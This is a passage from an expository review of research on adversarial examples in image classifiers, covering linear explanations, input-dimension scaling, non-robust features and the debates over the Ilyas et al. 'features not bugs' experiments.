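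Overfitting can produce this tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise and trained two classifiers. One was allowed to misclassify some training images, and its weights stayed within about 3 degrees of the baseline direction. The other had to classify every training image correctly, including the noise, and its weights turned about 87 degrees from the baseline. The changes that fooled this second classifier were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks, even though the classifier was linear and the number of pixels hadn't changed.

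On the real digits, the tilt grew from 5% to 92% of a right angle as they loosened the penalty on large weights, and test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty. But the penalty helped only when it applied to the raw pixels. When they first rescaled every pixel to have the same variance, the weights tilted by 95% of a right angle even at the setting with the best accuracy. A few pixels at the edge of the image dominated those weights, because edge pixels hardly vary and rescaling magnifies their variation. An attacker could then change the label without touching the digit. Tilting can therefore enable concentrated attacks as well as spread-out ones, depending on where the data vary least.

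Tanay and Griffin hypothesize that deep networks suffer from a curved version of the same overfitting. Their findings for linear classifiers are consistent with Petersen and Zech's result about the angle between learned and true weights. The attack still works by adding up aligned terms, and the tilt explains why a small total is enough.

### The square-root rule

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give an answer that lies between growth with n and no growth at all. They ask how large a network's weights actually are. Before training, software draws each neuron's weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of its inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. In a single neuron connected to all d pixels, the average weight then has a size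 of about 1/√d. Lining up d terms of that size gives

$$\varepsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \varepsilon\sqrt d$$

Goodfellow and colleagues held the average weight fixed, so they found that the attacker's aligned shift grows in proportion to n. With the weights set as described above, the image's own score stays about the same size however many pixels there are, whereas Tanay and Griffin assumed that it grows as fast as the shift. With a limit of 8/255, the aligned shift for a neuron with these weights is about 1.4 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 11 for a 256 × 256 one.

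For the shift to stay constant as images get larger, the average rate in the input gradient would have to fall like 1/d. Setting the starting weights that small would fix the problem in theory, but in a deep network the signal would shrink to almost nothing before it reached the output, and training would fail.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same rule holds for networks of ReLU layers at the start of training, whether each neuron connects to every input or only to a small patch of the image. They assume that each ReLU sets half its inputs to zero regardless of the weights, that the weights average zero with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, and that weights in different layers are independent. The L2 length of a logit's gradient then doesn't depend on d, and its L1 length, which determines how much an L∞ attack can change the logit, grows like √d.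 The arrangement of the layers hardly matters. The proof doesn't cover residual networks, a widely used design in which some connections skip layers.

Training changes the weights, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to trained networks. The paper tested these by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and training networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. After ordinary training, the average L1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and networks trained on larger images were easier to fool.

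This seems to contradict the test on enlarged digits, in which size made no difference. One possible reason is that a support vector machine's penalty on the length of its weights removes any sensitivity that doesn't help it fit the data. A deep network starts with random weights, and when several pixels are always exact copies of one another, ordinary training does little to remove its sensitivity to differences between them. Consistent with this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that as training went on, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap widened with √d. They suggest that away from the training data, a network may tend to revert to its initial gradients.

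Training beyond the point of lowest loss raised test accuracy a little further but made the networks considerably easier to fool, which also lends some support to Tanay and Griffin's idea of overfitting.

Robust training weakens the link between image size and vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks trained on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps and stays within a size limit. The stronger the attack used in training, the less vulnerability depended on image size, and the dependence disappeared at about the point where accuracy began to fall. A network trained this way on enlarged images behaved as if it had first shrunk them back to 32 × 32. With real photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, PGD training gave a much better combination of accuracy and robustness at full size than on shrunken copies,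 so extra pixels can help if training counters the sensitivity they add. The √d growth therefore results from how people usually initialise and train networks, so it may be avoidable.

These experiments used very small perturbations. In those that varied image size, the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, or about a fifth of an 8-bit step. A linear approximation is most accurate for changes that small.

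### How straight is the path?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested whether gradient size alone predicts how easily a network can be fooled. They trained CIFAR-10 networks by six methods, including penalties on the gradient and training on attacked images, then attacked them with PGD, limiting changes to 0.5% of the pixel range. Networks with the same average gradient size were almost equally vulnerable, whatever the training method. PGD can exploit curvature in a network's function, so if curvature mattered much, the vulnerability of these networks should have differed. For changes this small, the first-order effect (the part that the gradient at the original image predicts) therefore seems to dominate.

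Another way to test linearity is to count how often a network's output changes slope along a straight line through input space. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the line divides into segments, and the output changes at a constant rate on each one. A new segment begins wherever a ReLU switches on or off. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) devised an algorithm that finds all these points exactly by following the line through the network one layer at a time. They applied it to lines from a test image to a version that FGSM had altered enough to change the label.

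The lines between images and their altered versions crossed many switching points, so the two did not lie in a single linear region. For normally trained networks on one of the two image collections tested, the FGSM direction had a median of 1.36 times as many segments per unit of length as a random direction. The lower quartile was 0.99, so for about a quarter of the images the FGSM direction had no more segments per unit of length than a random one.

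This rules out an image and its adversarial version sharing one exact linear region. But the linear account doesn't require exact linearity, and the curves that Goodfellow and colleagues plotted already had bends. Sotoudeh and Thakur accept that a roughly constant gradient would be enough, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on every segment along the line, weighted by the segment's length. The average error was more than 250%, and they conclude that the linear approximation is poor over this distance.

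This serious objection concerns the whole gradient, but the attack's effect depends only on the part of the gradient that lies along the attack direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a gradient can change a great deal without changing much in any one direction. Suppose the original gradient's coordinates follow a normal distribution and the change is a random vector 2.5 times as long as that gradient. The slope along the FGSM direction would then typically change by only about 6%. Real changes in the gradient need not be random, so this doesn't prove that the linear account is right, but it shows that a 250% error in the whole gradient is compatible with a nearly constant slope along the attack direction, which is the point in dispute.

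There is better evidence that nonlinearity matters at the perturbation sizes people usually test. Attacks that recompute the gradient after each small step, such as PGD, beat FGSM, and Salvatore and colleagues cite this as a weakness of the linear account. If the gradient at the original image were all an attacker needed, the extra steps would not help.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer linear segments than ordinary networks for the same change in the input. The trained networks were more linear near the test images and also harder to fool, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear". A network is vulnerable when its slope is steep and stays steep over the length of the attack, so even a perfectly linear function can be safe if its gradient is small enough.

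### Proofs for random networks

Three theoretical papers give conditions under which following the gradient fools networks with random weights. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Shacham (2020) consider networks in which each layer is narrower than the one before it. They prove that for most such networks and most inputs x with d coordinates, following the gradient finds a change of L2 length on the order of ‖x‖/√d that fools the network. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A Single Gradient Step Finds Adversarial Examples on Random Two-Layers Neural Networks*, show that one step is enough when there is a single hidden layer, even if that layer has many more than d neurons. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers, if their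 widths are not too unequal.

A rough calculation shows where the √d comes from. An input with d coordinates of typical size 1 has length √d. With weights scaled in the usual way, the output and the length of its gradient are both around 1. If the gradient stays nearly constant, a step of length about 1 along it is therefore enough to bring the output to zero. That step is about √d times shorter than the input, and for a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the gradient does stay nearly constant, which it does because the step changes each hidden neuron's total input only slightly, so few neurons switch on or off.

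Bartlett and colleagues conclude that these random networks are vulnerable because they compute functions very close to linear. They also show that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random network with enough layers can be nearly constant, leaving an attacker no slope to exploit. These are the strongest results in favour of the linear account, but they concern untrained networks. The proofs don't establish whether training would steepen, bend or flatten the slopes.

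### The region a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues study the whole set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 90%, rather than a single line away from an image. They estimate that this set has about 3,060 dimensions, but their "dimension" is a measure of how evenly samples from the set spread out. In the strict sense, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for any network, including a robust one. This is because a network's output changes continuously with the pixels, so an image above the 90% mark can vary slightly in every direction and stay above it.

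From the many samples they made out of random noise, they find the directions in which these vary independently and the variance $\lambda_j$ in each. The participation ratio is then

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5 because one direction accounts for most of the spread. The figures of 3,060 for the network and about 10 for photographs come from this formula.

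The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a flat sheet, the second neighbour is typically about 41% farther away than the first. In 20 dimensions it is only 3.5% farther, and in 500 dimensions 0.14%. By this method, the photographs have about 20 dimensions and the network's set has at least 500. The estimate for the network is only a lower bound because the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the dimension.

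The gap appears in other models too. For a standard network trained on ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The images that CLIP matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" all look like noise to a person, as do those it matched strongly with a string of random letters. Both sets spread over more than 135,000 dimensions.

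These numbers depend partly on where the samples start. Uniform random noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a tiny change is enough to make the network confidently classify noise as "cat", the samples are little more than the original noise, and their participation ratio will be close to the maximum regardless of the set's other properties. The figure of 3,060 therefore partly reflects how close every noise image is to "cat". Goodfellow and colleagues saw signs of this in 2014. Their CIFAR-10 network gave some class a probability above 50% on 93.4% of pure noise images, and a single gradient step made it classify noise as a chosen class 75% of the time, averaged over the ten classes.

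Salvatore and colleagues compared the participation ratios of 18 CIFAR-10 models with their robust accuracy, the share of test images a model still labels correctly under a set of strong attacks with a limit of 8/255. The models came from RobustBench, a public ranking of how well classifiers resist attack. More robust models tended to have lower ratios, although nobody had trained them to lower the ratio. The sets with the lowest ratios were also the farthest from random noise, with an average squared distance of about 600, while for the highest ratios the distance fell towards zero.

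Even the most robust models had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. In the model with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest ratios produced a few samples that a person can recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer, which suggests that the ratio reflects more than the starting noise. But a model with 43% robust accuracy had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so a classifier can become much more robust while the ratio for one class stays almost as high as in an undefended network. The correlation also doesn't show that a wide spread causes the vulnerability, because robust training could lower both the ratio and the number of successful attacks.

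In ordinary networks, the linear account fits well with the hypothesis of Salvatore and colleagues, although they present theirs as an alternative. If a classifier is linear, the inputs that score above some threshold fill one side of a flat boundary. They can vary freely in every direction except the one along the weights, so under the linear account we would expect a participation ratio close to the maximum. The linear account explains how a small step reaches such a region, and the measurements indicate how widely the region extends.

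A linear model cannot fully account for the new measurements of robust networks. One side of a flat boundary is always vast, so a network can confine "deer" to a narrower region only if its function bends. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argued that a linear model can't be constant around each training image and still give different images different outputs, whereas a network with a hidden layer can. This also fits Sotoudeh and Thakur's findings, since a robust network can be unusually straight near the test images and bend mostly farther away.

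## What the tiny changes carry: non-robust features

The linear account explains how an attacker can exploit a network's input gradient, but not why training makes the network sensitive to faint patterns all over the image. Tanay and Griffin attribute this sensitivity to overfitting. Another possibility is that the patterns predict the label in new images as well as in the training set, in which case a network becomes more accurate by using them, even though people can't see them.

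### One strong clue and ten thousand weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this idea with a toy problem. Each input has d + 1 coordinates and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small positive number, so each is only weakly correlated with the label.

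With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak coordinates cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the mean at 0.03. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong coordinate.

Now suppose an attacker shifts every weak coordinate by 0.06 towards the wrong label. The mean moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. Averaging reduces independent noise, but it doesn't reduce a shift that all the coordinates share. The shift is only 6% of each weak coordinate's standard deviation, and it would hardly matter to the strong coordinate, whose value is +1 or −1.

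A cleverer classifier can't avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most r, and the attacker can shift each coordinate by at least 2η, then its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,r$$

With p = 95%, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

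In ordinary data, the strong coordinate and the weak ones point in opposite directions on about 5% of inputs, and a very accurate classifier has to follow the weak coordinates there. The attack reverses the weak coordinates on every input, so the conflict now occurs about 95% of the time, or 19 times as often. These attacked inputs look exactly like the natural conflicts, so the classifier follows the weak coordinates again and is wrong, except where it would have made a mistake on ordinary data.

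The bound holds for any amount of training data, because even the most accurate classifier possible relies on the weak coordinates. The vulnerability is therefore different from overfitting. The bound also applies to every classifier, whereas a more flexible classifier was harder to fool in the bright-line problem that Fawzi and colleagues studied.

Training affects which coordinates a classifier uses. Tsipras and colleagues show that when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 97.5%, a linear support vector machine trained in the ordinary way is over 99% accurate without an attack but less than 1% accurate under attack. Training it on attacked inputs makes it rely on the strong coordinate instead, and its accuracy is then p with or without an attack, as long as the shifts are smaller than 1.

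In the toy problem, good classifiers are easy to fool because the useful signal in the data is spread over thousands of weak coordinates, which a classifier must add up to average out the noise. The toy problem also suggests why attacks transfer between classifiers. The attack depends only on whether each coordinate is positively or negatively correlated with the label, so it works on any classifier that learned to use the weak coordinates, including one trained on a different sample.

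Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern with handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly linked to the label, whereas a robustly trained one ignored them. Ordinary training on only the more informative pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy but made it easier to fool.

The toy problem partly assumes its conclusion. The noise in its weak coordinates is independent, so pooling them works extremely well, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph vary together. The toy problem also rules out a classifier that is both very accurate and robust, although human vision suggests one may exist for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks may use brittle evidence even when a better solution exists.

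### What counts as a feature

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turn the distinction between the strong and weak coordinates into general definitions. They call any function f that turns an input into a number a feature, and they scale each one to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes, a feature is ρ-useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

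for some ρ above zero, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful if it still does so, with γ above zero, when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ of zero or more. In the toy problem with 10,000 weak coordinates, simple arithmetic gives these values:

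| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness when every coordinate shifts by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| The strong coordinate | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak coordinate | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| The average of all weak coordinates, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The average counts as one feature even though it draws on 10,000 coordinates. The attack makes tiny changes to the input, each 6% of a standard deviation, which together shift the feature by about 1.9 standard deviations.

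Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in real data. For a linear feature with weights a, the robust usefulness splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The numerator is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can add to the weighted sum, which for an L∞ limit is the L1 norm of the weights. The denominator is how much the sum normally varies across the data. A feature is fragile if a small perturbation can change it a lot compared with its normal variation.

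Goh split CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs into their main independent patterns of variation. No single pattern was both useful and non-robust, and fine-grained patterns tended to be neither very useful nor very robust. But combining all the non-robust patterns, each with the sign that favoured the right class, produced a feature that was useful and non-robust, much as averaging does in the toy problem.

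He also found a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though the fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but argue that their experiments rule out such mixtures as an explanation for real networks, because another network would learn nothing from changes to the useless part alone.

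A non-robust feature need not involve many coordinates either. Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with different means and the same variances. The best weight for each coordinate is its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Their weights are 1 and 40, and a typical score is 1 + 4 = 5. Moving the second coordinate by 0.125 brings that score to zero, whereas the first would have to move by 5. The second coordinate is fragile because its values vary so little within each class that a change with a small L2 length is large relative to that variation.

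Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in all directions. Training against L2 attacks has an effect similar to adding variance in every direction, which reduces the weight on coordinates like the second one.

### Removing fragile features from the training data

If networks are vulnerable because their training data contain fragile features, removing those features should make them harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. They first trained a robust network on images altered by PGD with an L2 limit of 0.5. (Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2.3 steps of 1/255 per coordinate.)

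They then used the robust network to build a new training set. For each original photograph, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer had nearly the same values as for the original. They gave the result the original's label. Any pattern that the robust network does not use comes from the random photograph, so it should have no connection with that label.

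Finally, they trained a new network on these images using standard training and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they built a second training set the same way, but with a standard network instead of the robust one.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under attack, L2 limit 0.25 | Under attack, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
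| Robust training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, "robust" images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, "non-robust" images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control shows that blending two photographs does not by itself produce robustness. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the images do not merely encode the first network's weights. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps did not break the network trained on "robust" images, so its robustness at these limits is probably not due to a weak test.

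*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a published reply to critics, concludes that neither the architecture nor the training method can be the whole cause of a network's fragility, because the same architecture and ordinary training can produce a fragile or a fairly robust network depending on the data. Training on the robust dataset also recovered only part of the robustness of the network used to create it, so other causes may also contribute.

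### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In the paper's best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested the perturbations directly. They chose a target class for each training image and used PGD to alter the image so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labeled the altered image with the target class. To a person, the resulting training set looks full of mistakes, such as a clear photograph of a bird labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

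In one version, they chose the target class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every cat was labeled "deer". They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
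| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network with random targets had almost nothing visible to learn from, because birds appeared under all ten labels. The perturbations connected the images with their labels, and they were enough to teach the network to recognise real birds and cats.

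Fixed targets provide a harder test because the visible features of each class are consistently paired with a wrong label. A network that learned the visible pattern of a cat would classify every real cat as "deer". To recognise a real cat, it has to use what it learned from photographs of birds with faint "cat" perturbations. The network gave the true class for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted class for 16.2%, so it relied more on the perturbations than on what a person would see.

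Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on a robust network. These rarely change that network's answer, so they should carry little information about the target. With fixed targets, the new network gave the true class for 5.8% of the images and the shifted class for 65.5%, so relabelling images after an arbitrary small perturbation is not enough to produce the effect. The networks trained on the original perturbations also did well on a newer set of test photographs, with 44% accuracy for fixed targets and 55% for random ones, so the results do not depend on quirks of the standard test set.

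The experiment also bears on transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on perturbations made for a ResNet-50, a common image network. The architectures that learned most from those perturbations also tended, when trained normally, to be fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. If two networks use the same fragile features, a change to those features should affect both.

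The linear account doesn't predict these results. It applies equally to weights that are pure noise, but perturbations matched to noise would not help a new network recognise cats. Overfitting alone doesn't predict them either, because patterns that are accidents of one training run should be useless on new photographs. However, overlapping features inside the network may be another way to explain the experiment.

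### Is the new network just a copy?

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper in August 2019. One of them, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), compares the experiment to distillation, in which one network learns by imitating another's outputs. On this view, the altered images contain information about how the first network makes its decisions, and the second network recovers that information.

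Engstrom and colleagues answer that the effect also appears when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. They claim it learns the same features instead. If the first network's sensitivity came only from patterns that are useless on new photographs, a copy of those patterns would be useless too.

This seems right, but "feature" then means whatever one trained network can pass to another through its perturbations. The experiment shows that this includes useful information about real images. It doesn't identify the patterns or show that each one exists in the photographs independently of how networks process them.

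### Adversarial examples with nothing useful in them

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that useful patterns are not necessary. He attacked one CIFAR-10 network while requiring ten others, trained from different random starting weights, to keep giving the correct answer. The attack minimised the sum of two losses:

$$L(f, x, t) + \text{average of } L(f_i, x, y)$$

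The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the target class t, and the second keeps the other networks $f_i$ on the true class y. If all the networks share a useful feature, changing it would raise the second term, so the attack has to exploit something specific to f.

Adversarial examples can fool a network without carrying information about the target class. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, the attack fooled f 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as ordinary PGD. But only 0.8% of its examples made a newly trained network choose the target class, compared with 52.1% for PGD. A network trained on the new examples with fixed targets gave the true class for only 2.5% of ordinary test images and the shifted class for 75.9%.

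Nakkiran's results for ordinary PGD support Ilyas and colleagues less strongly than their own results do. With the L∞ limit, his network gave the true class 23.7% of the time and the shifted class 40.4%. The network clearly learned something from the perturbations, but the visible content had more influence. With an L2 limit of 2.5, five times the original experiment's, the order reversed, with 33.2% for the true class and 27.3% for the shifted class. Whether a network relies more on the perturbations or the visible content seems to depend on the details of the attack and training.

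He also built a problem with no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of them have the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier can resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a deep network was trained until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changing the pixels by 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the training data. Overfitting causes the fragility here, much as in Tanay and Griffin's experiments on black and white images.

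Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such examples exist and said they had never meant to rule them out. They claim that fixing a network's bugs won't eliminate adversarial examples as long as the network also learns features that are useful but fragile. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other networks, and that a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary data, which supports their explanation of transfer. Both points are fair, but the second doesn't establish how many ordinary adversarial examples come from bugs and how many from fragile features.

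Nakkiran pointed out that the original experiment implies someone who can alter training images imperceptibly could ruin the finished classifier while leaving every label correct. If each training image is faintly perturbed towards the next class, the network learns to associate that perturbation with the current label. By his calculation, the original results imply that such a network would shift its answers by one class on 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

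### Do robust features leak into the perturbations?

Goh (2019) raised a problem with the random-target version in *Robust Feature Leakage*. A perturbation too small to reverse a robust feature can still shift it slightly. Suppose a feature has a value of 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can change it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature's average is zero under both labels. The attack then raises the feature by 0.1 in every image newly labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every image newly labelled "dog". The feature now weakly predicts the new labels, so a network could learn to use it.

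To measure this, Goh took ten robust features from a robust linear classifier and trained another linear classifier on only those features. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, well above the 10% expected from guessing. With fixed targets, it reached 6.81%. (Goh compares the first figure with an accuracy of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The corresponding CIFAR-10 accuracy was 63.3%.)

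Leakage explains part of the random-target result, and perhaps more than Goh measured, since he used only linear features. It does not explain the fixed-target result. There, a robust feature of a cat still indicates "cat" while the label is "deer", and a nudge of 0.1 can't change this. Ilyas and colleagues say they included the fixed-target version partly for this reason, and Goh agrees that it is better supported.

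### Features that depend on the training method

The original experiments all used supervised learning, in which the network learns to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should also help networks trained in other ways. They compare non-robust features to backdoor patterns, which can predict a label perfectly without meaning anything.

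They rebuilt the robust and non-robust training sets and trained networks on them with three methods that don't require labels. One trains the network to give similar internal values to different crops and recolourings of the same image, another to fill in missing parts of an image, and the third to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal values and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached when trained on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these three methods and supervised learning was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones.

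Adversarial examples followed the same division, transferring well between different architectures trained by supervised learning but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. This weakens any claim that every good vision system will find the same faint patterns.

It is less clear that the patterns are useless. In the non-robust training set, the visible content comes from a randomly chosen photograph and is unrelated to the label. Training without labels strongly favors representing that content and does little to preserve a faint pattern whose only special property is that it predicts a label. The low ratio may therefore show that methods trained this way ignore the pattern, which could still be informative.

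Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, to test networks trained on the robust images. With an L∞ limit of 4/255, a network trained by supervised learning had only 12.37% accuracy, and networks trained by other methods did even worse. Part of the difference from the earlier results is that this limit allows larger changes. Changing every coordinate by 4/255 gives an L2 length of about 0.87, compared with at most 0.5 before. But the results still cast doubt on the idea that the training set contains only robust features.

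### Measuring how common each kind is

Some adversarial examples may use shared features, while others exploit one network's peculiarities. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) counts each kind using four additional networks that have the same architecture and training as the attacked one but different random starting weights.

Crawford and colleagues average the four networks' output probabilities and measure how much the averages change when the image is altered. They then divide that change by the typical difference between real images of the original and target classes. A score of 1 means that the alteration affects the other networks about as much as replacing the image with a real one of the target class. A score near 0 means that it barely affects them, and the researchers call such an example an adversarial bug.

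To check the score, they used Nakkiran's method to generate examples designed not to fool the other networks. After the small rotations, crops and colour changes used in training, about 86% of these examples went back to their original label, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the target label 95% of the time. Training on the non-transferring examples gave 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary PGD. Low-scoring examples thus tend to be unstable and to contain little useful information.

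The table shows the percentage of successful CIFAR-10 attacks with a score below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little.

| L∞ limit | Ordinary training | SAM | Training on PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
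| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

At the customary limit of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks on an ordinary network affect the other networks strongly. At 1/255, most do not. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often take less change to exploit than features do, but that gradient attacks favour features once the limit allows it. (The high percentages in the last column describe a smaller number of successes, because robust training prevents many attacks altogether.)

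SAM seems to remove bugs without making the features more robust. The smallest L∞ change that manipulated features averaged 0.013 in both ordinary and SAM-trained networks, but 0.051 in networks trained on PGD examples. On a second dataset, of photographed digits, SAM reduced low-scoring attacks to 0.2% or less at every limit tested.

The method also offers an explanation for why "robust" training sets give weak protection. In a replication with an L∞ limit of 8/255, a network trained on PGD examples had 61.6% accuracy under attack, while one trained on robust images had only 2.0%. Fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on the second network scored below 0.10, although low scores would be expected if the network mainly had bugs. Crawford and colleagues infer that the robust images still contain fragile features and that networks learn them again through ordinary training.

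The paper acknowledges that the distinction between the two kinds is not sharp. A very small perturbation may change a shared feature just enough to push one network over its decision boundary while the others, with slightly different boundaries, stay confident in the original answer. That perturbation would count as a bug, even though a larger one in the same direction would count as feature manipulation. Some of the fall from 64.3% to 0.2% could come from this effect. The score could also be wrong in the other direction, because four networks with the same architecture might share a weakness unrelated to the data. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the broader findings that both kinds exist and that ordinary attacks at 8/255 rarely depend on one network's peculiarities.

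### Dense, weak features and sparse, strong ones

The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues has one strong coordinate and thousands of weak ones. Later theory divides image features in a similar way. Robust features are sparse and strong, meaning they appear in only a few places but stand out there, while non-robust features are dense and weak, meaning they are faintly present almost everywhere.

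In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li analyzed a small convolutional network trained on artificial data containing both sparse and dense features. They proved that ordinary training mainly learns the dense features, because together these provide more evidence, and that an attacker can then fool the network by changing the input to counteract them. Training on attacked inputs strengthens the sparse features and suppresses the dense ones.

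In Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's earlier theory of "feature purification", the dense part is in the network's weights. During ordinary training, each neuron learns a main feature but also picks up a small mixture of many others. Training on attacked inputs purifies the features by removing much of this mixture.

Such a mixture can be harmless on real images but useful to an attacker. Suppose a neuron gives its main feature a weight of 1 and each of 2,500 other features a weight of +0.02 or −0.02. If a real image contains 25 of those others at full strength, and their weights have unrelated signs, they typically change the neuron's total by only 0.02 × √25 = 0.1. An attacker who changes all 2,500 by 0.02, each in the direction that increases the total, raises it by 2,500 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 1, as much as switching on the main feature.

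The two theories differ on what the attacker exploits. In the 2025 analysis, the dense features predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues propose. In the purification theory, the small weights need not help the network. In both, the attacker must coordinate many faint contributions, so we can't tell from a successful attack alone whether those contributions carry useful information.

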